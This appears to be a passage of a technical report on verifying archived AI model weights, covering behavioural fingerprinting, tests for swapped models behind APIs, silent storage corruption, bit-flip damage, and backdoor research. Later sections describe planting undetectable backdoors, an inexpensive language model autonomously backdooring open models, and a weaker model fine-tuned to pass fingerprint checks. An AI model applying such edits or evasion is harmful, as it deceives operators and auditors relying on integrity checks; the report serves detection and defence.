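2. Run them at several batch sizes on each type of chip that served the model, and record the 20 most probable tokens at each position. At 8 bytes per entry this takes 80 megabytes per run.
3. Measure how much the honest runs differ from each other, and set the tolerance a little wider.
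4. Run some deliberately wrong versions, such as one with an old chat template, and confirm that they fall outside the tolerance.
5. Store the records with the model and include them in the signed manifest.
6. On revival, feed in the same texts and compare.

The tolerance, in percentage points, must depend on the token's probability. If rounding shifts a token's score by 0.01, its probability p changes by about 0.01 × p × (1 − p), which is a quarter of a percentage point for a token at 50% but only a hundredth of a point for one at 99%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation as a function of the token's probability for several batch sizes on four kinds of chip, which is the sort of data a custodian would need. To avoid trying every acceptable set-up in step 3, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that staff make one small change they are willing to accept, such as 8-bit working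 memory, and flag anything that deviates more than that change does.

Karvonen and colleagues also have a sharper test for anyone who holds the weights. A server that picks tokens at random gets its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. A second run with the same seed should pick the same token nearly every time, and in their tests it did so for more than 98% of tokens. When the two runs disagree, the checker can compare the two tokens' scores. If the checker's top token scores 7.40 and the token in the saved answer scores 7.38, rounding could easily explain the gap, but it could hardly explain a score of 4. By averaging the gaps, they could detect within 300 tokens a copy with its weights cut to 4 bits, with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the chance that a test gives a randomly chosen altered case a higher score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

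Their second method compares the model's internal values, compressing the thousands computed for each token into a few dozen or fewer. It detects the 4-bit copy from two tokens. A developer could archive such fingerprints in a few megabytes. Chauvin and colleagues note that researchers have used published token probabilities to work out hidden details of a commercial model's design, so either kind of record needs some protection. A developer could keep the records private and publish only their hash.

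### Tests of whether two services run the same model

Outsiders usually have no weights, seeds or internal numbers, so they must work from the answers alone. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out the basic method. An auditor collects several answers to each prompt from the service and several from a trusted copy of the model. A formula compares the answers position by position and measures how much more those from the same source resemble each other than those from different sources. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups. If the shuffled groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, the two models are probably different.

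With about ten answers per prompt, this test had a median power of 77.4%, according to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026), so it typically caught an altered model about three times out of four. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the test's power against quantized versions of smaller models was usually close to 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. Different inference software could also make two unaltered copies of the same model look different.

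Chauvin and colleagues improved on it in 2025 by using token probabilities where a service reveals them. They send the single letter "x" as a prompt and record the log probabilities of candidates for the first token of the answer. Suppose two candidates averaged −0.5 and −1.2 in the reference runs and average −0.6 and −1.0 now. The differences are 0.1 and 0.2, so the score is their average, 0.15, and shuffling the reference and current runs shows whether that is more than noise. On 290 altered versions of five small open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.915, against 0.670 for Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test, at about a thousandth of the cost. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 commercial services. None of the providers they asked confirmed a change, so the false-alarm rate in real use is unknown.

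A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that doesn't use token probabilities. The auditor looks for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, because even the slightest change to the model breaks the tie. If an unchanged model picks each token half the time, three answers will all be the same with probability 2 × (1/2)^3, or 25%, and the auditor would wrongly suspect a change. With ten answers, the probability falls to 0.2%. The researchers averaged over five such prompts with three answers each and reached an AUC of 0.9, or 0.87 for one step of fine-tuning. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 services. For one of these, the provider confirmed in a public notice that it had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

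This test suits a service that people monitor from day to day, but probably not a model revived after thirty years. When two companies served the same model, a prompt that was tied at one was only moderately more likely than other prompts to be tied at the other. New hardware would presumably break many ties too, so a good revival would fail the test.

*API-TAIL*, from October 2026, accounts for differences among honest services. It calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, corrects for an overall shift in temperature, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. It sets the threshold by running the claimed model in 16 to 19 acceptable configurations. At 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was never higher than 6.9%. In simulations where providers secretly answered 10% of requests with another model, the test used 200 requests and caught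 at least 69% of these providers in 13 of 16 settings. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test, held to the same false-alarm standard, caught none in the main comparison.

The failures matter for archives because a lost model would most likely be replaced by a closely related one. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. *API-TAIL* caught almost none of the cases when 10% of the answers were replaced, and 7% of the cases when 25% were. Replacing the whole model should be easier to detect than replacing a quarter of the answers, but the study did not test that.

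An auditor of a retired secret model has no trusted copy to sample from. As *From Models to Services* notes, outsiders can compare a closed model only with its own past answers. *API-TAIL* scores new answers with a trusted model. An auditor could reverse this by taking answers that users saved in 2026 and calculating how improbable they are under the revived model. If the revived model is a different one, more of the old answers than expected should be improbable.

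A dishonest custodian could prepare for any test whose prompts it knew. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work by Zhang, Li and Wang, who fine-tuned a weaker model to pass as another in fingerprint checks. Outsiders should therefore hold some of the prompts and recorded answers, and reveal them only on the day of the test.

### The reply from those who insist on bytes

Supporters of hashing object that every behavioural test samples only a tiny part of what a model can do. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible prompts of ten tokens, of which the custodian in the example above would try 1,000. A hash covers all 16 trillion bits of the weights. An insider who planted a hidden backdoor would leave ordinary answers unchanged, so the usual prompts would be unlikely to expose it.

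A behavioural test that tolerates normal hardware noise will also accept deliberate changes of the same size. When Karvonen and colleagues treated outputs from different GPUs as acceptable, their standard score barely detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in a mixture-of-experts model. The AUC was only 0.77 even with 10,000 tokens, although combining the scores differently helps with rare errors. A hash check has no such tolerance, and it is much easier to perform because it does not require getting the stored model running again.

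These objections show that a behavioural test can't replace a hash. But a hash can't replace a behavioural test either, because it covers only the stored files, and Anthropic's users got bad answers from a model whose weights were fine. The two checks are most useful together, since the combination of results helps to locate a fault:

| | Outputs within tolerance | Outputs outside tolerance |
|---|---|---|
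| **Hash matches** | The stored files are running, and on the tested prompts they behave as recorded | The fault is probably in the software, settings or hardware |
| **Hash does not match** | Someone converted or quantized the files, or changed them in a way the prompts don't reveal | The files are damaged, or belong to another model |

Staff should therefore check the hash first. Otherwise, if the outputs are wrong, they could spend months looking for a bug in a port when the cause is a damaged shard.

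A behavioural test can also reveal that the wrong file was archived, which no later hash check will do. If an engineer archived the May version of a model under the November version's name, the revived model's answers would not match those recorded from the public service in November. This works only if the recordings come from the live service, because the wrong model would match answers generated from the archived file.

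## How often does stored data change without anyone noticing?

The archivists' routine of re-reading and re-hashing every copy matters more if stored data often changes on its own. A custodian would have to check constantly if silent corruption damaged one model in ten every year, but if it damaged only one in ten thousand, a yearly check would be ample and the custodian should worry more about changes made by people. Few organisations have published measurements, and those that have did not all count the same thing.

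Neither the durability that vendors advertise nor the rate at which drives fail openly shows how often a drive that seems to be working returns the wrong data, though both are often used in place of that missing figure. Large cloud providers typically advertise eleven nines of durability, a 99.999999999% chance that a given file survives the year. For the 400 shards of the 2 TB example, that means one lost shard every 250 million years, which is a design target rather than an observed rate. The cloud storage company Backblaze publishes the failure rate of its own hard drives, and Tom's Hardware's *Cloud storage company releases its 2025 hard drive reliability report* gives it as 1.36% a year. That rate covers drives that staff know they have to replace.

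### Disks

*An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2008) was the first large study of silent corruption. It used logs from tens of thousands of NetApp storage systems, containing 1.53 million drives, over 41 months from January 2004. These systems store a checksum with every 4-kilobyte block and recompute it whenever they read the block. They also read through all their disks in the background about once every two weeks. The study counted a silent corruption when a drive returned a block without reporting an error but the checksum didn't match.

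The study found about 400,000 corrupted blocks, all on just 3,855 drives. At least one corrupted block appeared on 0.86% of nearline drives, the cheaper kind, and 0.065% of enterprise drives. The annual rates were 0.466% and 0.042%. Drives reported unreadable sectors far more often, on 9.5% of nearline and 1.4% of enterprise drives a year.

Much of the damage had causes other than bits fading on the disk. Some of the adapters that connect nearline drives to the rest of the system corrupted data passing through them. In one system, 92 drives developed bad blocks, which suggests that they shared a faulty part. Among nearline drives, 3.5% of one model had bad blocks in their first 17 months, compared with 0.27% of another. One drive model sometimes confirmed that it had saved data when it hadn't. A block checksum can't detect this, because the old block still matches its old checksum. NetApp's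 systems also record which file each block belongs to, and this exposed lost or misplaced writes on 365 drives. A custodian's own hash of the whole shard would also expose such writes.

*Silent Corruptions* (Kelemen, 2007) describes a test at CERN in which a program on about 3,500 machines wrote a known pattern into a 2 GB file, read it back about half an hour later and compared the two. In 41 petabytes of traffic, the program reported about 1,000 incidents on about 170 machines. Some were one or two flipped bits, which Kelemen traced to bad memory chips. In others, whole 64-kilobyte chunks held old data, either from an earlier round of the test or from elsewhere on the disk. These errors came in bursts and often accompanied disk commands that had timed out. The 3ware disk controllers showed these timeouts only in their extended diagnostics. This points to faults in the firmware of the controllers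 or drives rather than decay.

Rosenthal's *Bit Preservation* (2010) gives larger totals for the CERN test. The program wrote about 97 petabytes, and about 1.2 bytes in every billion were permanently wrong. In the set-up that Kelemen describes, the data sat on disk for about half an hour, so the errors are better evidence about writing and reading than about storage. Rosenthal instead assumes six months on disk when using them to calculate a limit on how long stored bits last. At 1.2 wrong bytes per billion, each new copy of the 2 TB model would contain 2,400 wrong bytes on average. If all the damage came in single 64-kilobyte chunks, about one copy in 27 would have a bad chunk, which a hash check straight after copying would catch.

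The hardware in both studies is now about twenty years old. These rates differed more than tenfold between drive models sold in the same years, so they are only a rough guide to a drive bought in 2026.

### Tape

A custodian would probably use tape to store a model that nobody needs for years. *Experiences and challenges running CERN's high capacity tape archive* (Cancio, Bahyl and colleagues, 2015) puts CERN's annual loss for 2012 to 2015 at around 10^-16 per bit. Even after improvements that had cut the number of files lost each year at least a hundredfold, this was still 1,000 to 10,000 times the error rate in the drives' specifications. Those specifications cover only the drive and the tape, while CERN's figure includes everything else that can happen to a cartridge.

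While moving its archive to newer tapes, CERN found 13 cartridges with large unreadable portions. The manufacturer's laboratory found scratches and holes along long stretches of tape and suspected that particles of foam or concrete, perhaps from drilling, had caused them. CERN traced the problem to two tape drives. With the manufacturer's help, it recovered 94% of the data on the damaged tapes, but it permanently lost 113 files. No drive specification would have predicted this damage. The loss was not silent, because the drives could not read the tape.

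The 10^-16 figure can't include every bit of every file lost in the incident. CERN's archive then held about 100 petabytes, or 8 × 10^17 bits, so a loss of 10^-16 a year would be about 80 bits. Even if the 113 lost files held only a megabyte each, they contained about 900 million bits. The figure would make sense if CERN counted each lost file as one error, but Cancio and colleagues don't define it further.

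Two other archives reported much higher figures. *Advancing Data Integrity in a Digital Preservation Archive* (Sherwinter and Wright, 2012) describes a check of the entire tape archive of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which found an error rate of 3.3 × 10^-14 per bit. It also cites a private conversation with the USC Shoah Foundation, which keeps video testimony from Holocaust survivors. Staff there had to correct 1,500 bits in 8 petabytes, or 2.3 × 10^-14 per bit. Both figures are errors per bit stored, counted at the time of a check, so they can't be converted to yearly rates without knowing how long the tapes had been stored. They also count errors that staff could repair, whereas CERN counted losses.

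Rife (2012), in *Fixity File Checking*, repeats a report that the Shoah Foundation was getting read errors on one in five of its tapes. The Library of Congress then read 600 TB from its own oldest tapes, compared the files with their stored hashes and found no errors. At the Shoah Foundation's rate, it should have found about 110. Rife concluded that something other than the tapes was contributing to the Foundation's errors. The two second-hand accounts may well describe the same errors, since eight petabytes would fill about 8,000 of the one-terabyte cartridges Rife mentions, and one in five of those is 1,600, close to the 1,500 bits.

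The Library found no errors, but that does not confirm CERN's rate. If the true rate were 6 × 10^-16 per bit, the Library's 600 TB (4.8 × 10^15 bits) would contain about three errors on average, and the Library would have had a 5% chance of finding none. So the test rules out rates much above 6 × 10^-16 but could not reliably have detected a rate of 10^-16.

CERN replaced its archive software in 2021. According to *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (2023), the new system preserves bits about as well as the old one, and the change did not touch the data on the tapes. However, CERN (2026) regards data as safe only once it is on tape, because it can't afford spare copies in the flash buffer that feeds the drives. It therefore requires transfer software to confirm that a file has reached tape. A developer archiving a model should likewise keep the original until the tape copy has passed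 a hash check.

### Flash and ceramic

Recent figures for flash drives mostly concern errors that the drives report. Enterprise Storage Forum's *Drive Reliability Studies* summarises research in which 20% of flash drives developed uncorrectable errors within four years, while 3.5% of hard drives developed bad sectors within 32 months. Those drives were in regular use, so the studies did not measure the risk of leaving a flash drive unpowered for ten years. Flash stores bits as electric charge, which slowly leaks away.

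Makers of glass and ceramic media hope to avoid decay almost entirely, but the media have no field record yet. CERN openlab's *Evaluation of Cerabyte* describes tests of one such product, which stores data as tiny QR codes in a ceramic layer on glass. CERN received its first samples in 2025 and read them with a microscope at 500 times magnification. The project still plans to model how reliably the system writes and reads data, and CERN thinks ceramic storage might take about ten years to become fast enough to be useful.

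### Processors that miscalculate

An intact file can fail its integrity check if the processor computing the hash makes a mistake. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a storage program at Alibaba that kept reporting corrupt data. After weeks of work, engineers found that one processor sometimes gave the wrong result for an instruction used to calculate checksums. In an archive, such a fault would make an intact shard look damaged, and the remedy is to repeat the check on another machine.

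A faulty processor can also damage data that it copies or converts. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes a processor at Meta that calculated 1.1 to the 53rd power as 0, when the answer is about 156. A program used such results as file sizes and treated some files as empty, so data went missing from a database. If a similar error damaged a checkpoint while a developer was saving it, before anyone had hashed it, the reference hash would match the damaged file.

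Faulty chips are more common than manufacturers intend. Wang and colleagues tested over a million processors at Alibaba and found that 361 per million silently gave wrong results. The figure at Google is about 1,000 per million, according to *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025). Early in 2025, Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues wrote in *Veritas* that there was no public data on how often such chips corrupt a program's results. Mitra and colleagues partly filled that gap in August, reporting a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or one every 51 days, for processors they knew to be faulty.

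A wrong hash is therefore unlikely in the 2 TB example. A check that takes two and a quarter hours has about a one in a thousand chance of running on a faulty processor, which then has about a 0.2% chance of making an error in that time, so the chance of a wrong hash is about two in a million per check. Over fifty years of monthly checks, the chance of at least one wrong hash is about 0.1%. This is only a rough average. A faulty chip tends to fail at particular operations, so some would never produce a wrong hash and others would do so repeatedly.

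Testing new machines is not enough. Alibaba caught 90% of its faulty processors before they went into service, but Google's tests before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines of one server type. Meta (2025) tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days and runs faster checks alongside normal work. Graphics chips (GPUs) have the same problem, which matters for a custodian who hashes the weights in GPU memory when reviving a model. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 23 defective GPUs from a large ByteDance cluster used to train language models. The faults often appeared as the chips aged, and error-correcting memory did not catch them. Standard tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, and ByteDance had more success repeating the exact training job that had gone wrong.

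### Expected damage to a 2 TB model

The model has 1.6 × 10^13 bits. At CERN's rate of 10^-16 per bit per year, the expected loss is 0.0016 bits a year, or 0.08 bits over fifty years. If every bit had the same small, independent chance of changing, a single tape copy would have about a 7.7% chance of any damage in that time. The other studies give very different pictures, partly because they measured different things:

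| Source | What it measured | Result | For the 2 TB example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bairavasundaram and colleagues | Drives with new silent corruption, per year | 0.466% nearline, 0.042% enterprise | If it fits on one drive, about a 1 in 215 or 1 in 2,400 chance a year |
| Kelemen, with totals from Rosenthal | Lasting silent corruption per byte written to disk | 1.2 × 10^-9 | 2,400 wrong bytes per new copy |
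| Cancio and colleagues | Permanent loss on tape, per bit per year | About 10^-16 | 0.0016 a year |
| Sherwinter and Wright | Errors found on tape, per bit stored | 2.3 to 3.3 × 10^-14 | About 0.4 to 0.5 wrong bits when checked |
| Rife | Errors in 600 TB read from old tapes | None | None expected |

Averages like these are misleading because errors cluster. The NetApp drives averaged 0.26 bad blocks each. If the bad blocks had been spread at random, about 23% of the drives would have had at least one, but only 0.25% did. Half of the drives with any bad blocks had three or fewer. The worst had 33,000, and about forty drives accounted for more than half of the total. Bad blocks also tended to be adjacent.

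Clustering makes damage to a given model rarer but larger. Suppose 1,000 retired models lose 80 bits between them over fifty years, which matches the average of 0.08 per model. If the errors are independent, about 77 of the models will have a wrong bit, usually just one. If all 80 errors fall together in one model, the other 999 will be undamaged. An overwritten 4-kilobyte block would replace 2,048 weights, which is more likely to affect the model's behaviour than one flipped bit.

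It is unclear whether CERN's figure of 10^-16 measures lost files or lost bits, and the risk to one tape copy over fifty years depends on which it is. The risk is about 1 in 13 if the figure measures files, but about 1 in 410,000 if it measures bits and they disappear in whole 4-kilobyte blocks.

Decay alone is a weak reason for monthly checks. At NetApp's nearline rate, a custodian with three copies, each on one disk, would expect about one silent corruption every 70 years. Checking after every write and running one full check a year would deal with most of this risk. Errors also tend to cluster. Once a nearline drive at NetApp had one bad block, it had about a 60% chance of having more within its first 17 months, so when a check fails, staff should immediately check everything else on that drive and on others attached to the same controller.

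### Rosenthal's petabyte for a century

Rosenthal, who worked on digital preservation at Stanford's libraries, asked how anyone could know that a storage system was reliable enough. He set what he considered a low bar, a 50% chance of keeping one petabyte undamaged for a hundred years. He compared stored bits with radioactive atoms and defined the bit half-life, H, as the time after which a bit has a 50% chance of having flipped. The chance that all n bits survive for t years is then

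P = 2^(−nt/H)

If bits fail independently and each has a half-life of H years, the chance that all n bits survive t years unchanged is 2^(−nt/H), which equals one half when H = nt. A petabyte is 8 × 10^15 bits, so a 50% chance of keeping one intact for 100 years requires a half-life of 8 × 10^17 years, about 60 million times the age of the universe.

To test within a year whether storage meets this target, an experimenter could watch a thousand one-petabyte systems. Rosenthal estimated that if the systems only just met the target, five of them would have a flipped bit by the end of the year, though his formula gives seven. The experimenter would have to buy and run an exabyte of storage to see a handful of errors, and the comparison used to detect them would need an error rate below one in 10^19. Moving the data to new hardware every five years doesn't make the target easier to meet, because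 the bits are at risk for the same total time and each move can add errors.

Rosenthal was just as critical of vendors' figures. Sun Microsystems claimed that one of its storage systems would run for an average of 2.4 million years before losing data. Rosenthal imagined a company that sold 20,000 such systems a year for ten years and watched each of them for ten years. After two decades, it would have 2 million system-years of data, less than one claimed average lifetime. Such figures come from models that assume independent failures and bug-free software, and that leave out operator error, attacks and insiders. Rosenthal was told that operator error had caused three-quarters of all data loss at the San Diego Supercomputer Center over twenty years.

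The main objection to the half-life model is that it assumes bits fail independently, as atoms decay. In *Beating Bit-Rot*, a set of notes on digital preservation, Jackson calls the model misleading for this reason. He argues that the chance of losing data need not depend on how much there is, and that disasters have almost nothing to do with single-bit errors. For instance, a fire that destroys a tape vault is equally likely whether the vault holds two terabytes or two petabytes.

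Rosenthal acknowledged that real errors are correlated but thought this strengthened his case. He argued that a long half-life would still be necessary but no longer sufficient. He is right about an archive with several copies, since one fault can damage all of them. Jackson has the better argument for a single copy. Far more of the NetApp drives stayed undamaged than the average error rate would suggest, so a system could have a poor half-life and still keep most collections intact.

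Rosenthal's conclusion about testing still holds despite this objection. If the main danger is a vault fire once in a thousand years, an experimenter needs records from thousands of vault-years, and storing more bits in each vault doesn't help.

Rosenthal's method also gives a shorter required half-life for a single model. A 50% chance of keeping 2 TB intact for fifty years requires a half-life of 8 × 10^14 years, a thousand times shorter than for the petabyte. In a 10-petabyte archive with that half-life, about 70 bits would flip each year, enough to measure. But no developer would accept a 50% chance. Keeping a single copy intact with 99.9% probability would require a half-life of 5.5 × 10^17 years, about 70% of Rosenthal's figure for the petabyte. In practice, a custodian would keep more than one copy instead of trying to prove that one was this reliable.

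### Data that would settle the rate for cold archives

None of these studies measured how often data changes when it sits unread for years, which is what a model's custodian most needs to know. Most of the disk and flash figures come from machines in constant use. Switching drives off may not protect their data. Rosenthal cites an accelerated ageing test of drives that were off almost all the time, in which 3.5-inch drives kept their data far less well than 2.5-inch ones.

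A useful record of each check would include the number of bytes read, the make and age of the medium, whether it had been powered, and the time since the last successful check. If the check failed, the record would also include whether the drive reported an error, which bytes had changed, and whether staff could repair them. Archives would have to publish the checks that passed too, because nobody can calculate a rate without them. They should count each burst of damage as one event and give its size separately, to avoid the ambiguity in CERN's figure.

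At a rate of 10^-16 per bit per year, observing ten errors would take a year of monitoring 12.5 petabytes. A developer with fifty retired models of 2 TB each has only 0.1 petabytes, so it would need 125 years. CERN could do it much faster because its tape software now manages more than an exabyte (Bügel, 2025, *CTA*), which would produce about 800 errors a year at the same rate. Storage companies could also contribute. NetApp has collected field data on almost 1.4 million flash drives, which Maneas, Mahdaviani and Emami (2020) analysed, and Backblaze (2026) has collected statistics on its drives for 13 years. AI developers could pool their fixity logs without disclosing anything about the weights.

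## Can tampering be found without a trusted hash?

Every check described so far compares stored files with an earlier record. A custodian who has lost the reference hash can instead inspect the weights for signs of alteration. This works for the worst accidents, which leave obvious signs, but much less well for changes that someone has tried to hide.

### What one flipped bit does

As the earlier example of a weight of 0.5 showed, the damage from a flipped bit depends on its position. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) gives the rule for floating-point weights. Counting the exponent bits from zero, a flip in bit j multiplies or divides the weight by 2^(2^j), whereas a flip in the fraction can only change it by a limited amount. A weight of 1/64, or 0.015625, would change as follows:

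| Bit flipped | bfloat16 | float16 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.01575 (0.8% larger) | 0.01564 (0.1% larger) |
| Highest exponent bit | 5.3 × 10^36 | 1,024 |

Any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its highest exponent bit, so flipping that bit makes the weight enormous. This is the most dangerous bit to flip, and about one in sixteen random flips in a 16-bit weight hits it. The next exponent bit is normally 1, and flipping it shrinks the weight to almost nothing, which has about the same effect as deleting one weight out of a trillion.

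Tests on running models show the same pattern. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) flipped bits in the calculations of the language model Phi while it answered yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 63% when the flip hit the highest exponent bit of a float16 number, and between 80% and 93% for the other positions. Bfloat16 was the most fragile of the formats tested. Unlike these calculation faults, a damaged weight in storage would affect the model every time it ran.

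A single damaged weight can ruin a model. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), one random exponent flip in the early layers of a model with 30 billion weights cut its accuracy to 6%. *SBFA* (2025) searched for individual bits that could do this kind of harm and found 15 in a model with 4 billion weights and 40 in one with 14 billion. Those counts are probably far too low, since a random flip did so much damage in the other study.

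Studies that flip several bits give widely varying results, partly because some choose the bits and others flip them at random. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an attack in which three chosen flips cut the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from 67% to zero. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights scored 41% after 500 flips and 15% after 5,000. Larger models held up better. After 5,000 flips, one with 70 billion weights scored 58%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 5%.

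*Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in a small model that stores its weights as 8-bit integers, which have no exponent. It flipped about three in every 10,000 bits, and only 26 of 500 trials ruined the model. At that rate, nearly five billion bits would flip in the 2 TB example, whereas CERN's loss rate for tape implies less than one flipped bit in fifty years.

A program that looks for the largest number in each tensor would find a weight of 5.3 × 10^36 in a single pass through the file. It would miss a change from 0.015625 to 0.01575, because both values are equally plausible. Such a change would hardly affect the model's behaviour, but the file would no longer be bit-identical to the original. Inspection could also miss larger damage, such as a faulty disk replacing one block of weights with another from the same model, because all the numbers would look normal.

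### Edits that barely affect test scores

A deliberate change to a model may barely affect its benchmark scores. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin altered GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. Its answers about other facts stayed the same. The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%.

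This result is weaker than it sounds, because a benchmark about toxic language would not be expected to detect a false claim about the Moon. One question about the first Moon landing would have exposed the edit, but an auditor would have to know which of a vast number of facts to ask about. Huynh and Hardouin worked for Mithril Security, which was about to release a tool for proving where a model came from, so they had a commercial reason to stress the danger.

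Edits of this kind no longer require an expert. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), an inexpensive language model planted backdoors in three open models with up to three billion weights, and their general ability scores stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Simple statistics on the weights did not reliably show the changes either. In 10 of 17 edits that spread across many weights, every tensor's overall size changed by less than 1%. Another edit changed only 6,144 of 1.24 billion weights. The paper recommends checking signed records and file hashes instead of relying on benchmark scores.

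### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, improved detectors cannot catch all such changes if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In one example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model works well, but the company keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get a rejected application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

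The theorem compares an honestly trained model, h, with a backdoored one, h′. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test D that runs in a practical amount of time (polynomial time, in technical terms), the difference

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h′) = 1]|

is negligible, where an output of 1 means that the test raises an alarm. A test that raises an alarm on 3% of honest models will then do so on almost exactly 3% of backdoored ones, so its alarms carry no information.

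Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which cover different models and different detectors:

- **Detectors that can only query the model.** This result covers any classifier. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, so finding one by trial and error is as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes only that secure signatures exist. It says nothing about a detector that can read the weights.
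- **Detectors that have the weights and the training data.** This result covers only two simple kinds of model, one based on "random Fourier features" and the other a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that go into training. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices, and about finding a faint pattern hidden in random data, are hard.

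The second result matters more for inspecting an archive, because a custodian can read the weights. However, it covers only two kinds of model, and a large language model is neither. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof relies on the honest weights coming from a known random distribution, which is not true of a trained language model's weights.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the theorem to networks with many layers, and its version holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The remaining layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. Under these conditions, the rates at which a test flags backdoored and honest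 models can differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring slowly growing factors. If the first layer compresses its input 10,000-fold, the difference is at most about one percentage point, so a test that flags 5% of honest models could flag only about 6% of backdoored ones. This backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that give nearly the same output, which is a narrower power than choosing the output.

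There is also a proof for language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, an extremely slow way of scrambling a program so that nobody can understand it, and even the untampered models in the proof must contain scrambled programs.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves a result that favours defenders when the attacker installs a backdoor only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. But the defender needs as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, and a custodian inspecting an old file normally has none. The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

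These theorems concern a dishonest trainer, who can choose among many models that honest training might have produced. None of them shows that an insider could alter an archived language model undetectably. The insider starts from one particular set of finished weights, and if even one untouched copy or trusted hash of those weights survives, comparing the model against it will reveal the change.

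### How well detectors work

TrojAI, a research programme of the American intelligence agencies, tested backdoor detectors for several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reading the weights is fast and works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison. This method becomes much less effective as models grow. Running the model and searching for the trigger was more successful but took far more computation. Clean models also caused false alarms, because they can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that behave much like backdoors.

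Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's files and runs the model. It relies on three common features of backdoored models. The trigger that activates the backdoor draws an unusual share of the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs the parts of a prompt. The model also tends to reproduce pieces of its poisoned training data, and incomplete versions of the trigger often work. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

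Less conventional triggers can defeat such tools. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak a backdoor activated by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. Another scanner, BAIT, looks for suspicious outputs instead of triggers. It reached an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), but in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) it missed backdoors triggered by prompt length.

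Two detectors from November 2026 examine the weights without running the suspect model on any text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token, then compares this with several clean fine-tuned models. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) uses a script to list the words that fine-tuning affected most, then has a language model compare the list with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

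Both methods start from a trusted version of the model before fine-tuning. A custodian might have one if the developer also archived an earlier stage of training, but would need a trusted hash or other evidence that it was intact. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for small add-on files called adapters, trained on labelled examples of clean and poisoned adapters.

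*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) comes closest to the case of an archive with one surviving copy and no hash. AI models examined one checkpoint at a time. They could read the weights and run the model but had nothing to compare it with. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 56% of the edited checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra recognised 73%, according to Bulut, but reached no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean ones, so it could hardly ever confirm that a model was unedited. The researchers then built an automatic detector from the features the AI auditors had used, and it did better.

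| Detector | What it needs | Tested on | Altered models found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Model files, and running the model | Models with 270 million to 14 billion weights | 36 of 41 | None |
| Khilar | Trusted earlier version and several clean fine-tuned models | Two models with about 360 million weights | 14 of 14 (part of the trigger named) | 0 of 6 in a related test |
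| Bulut | Trusted earlier version, clean fine-tuned models and a description of the intended change | One model with 270 million weights | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Labelled clean and poisoned adapters | Adapters for models with 2 to 3 billion weights | All | None |
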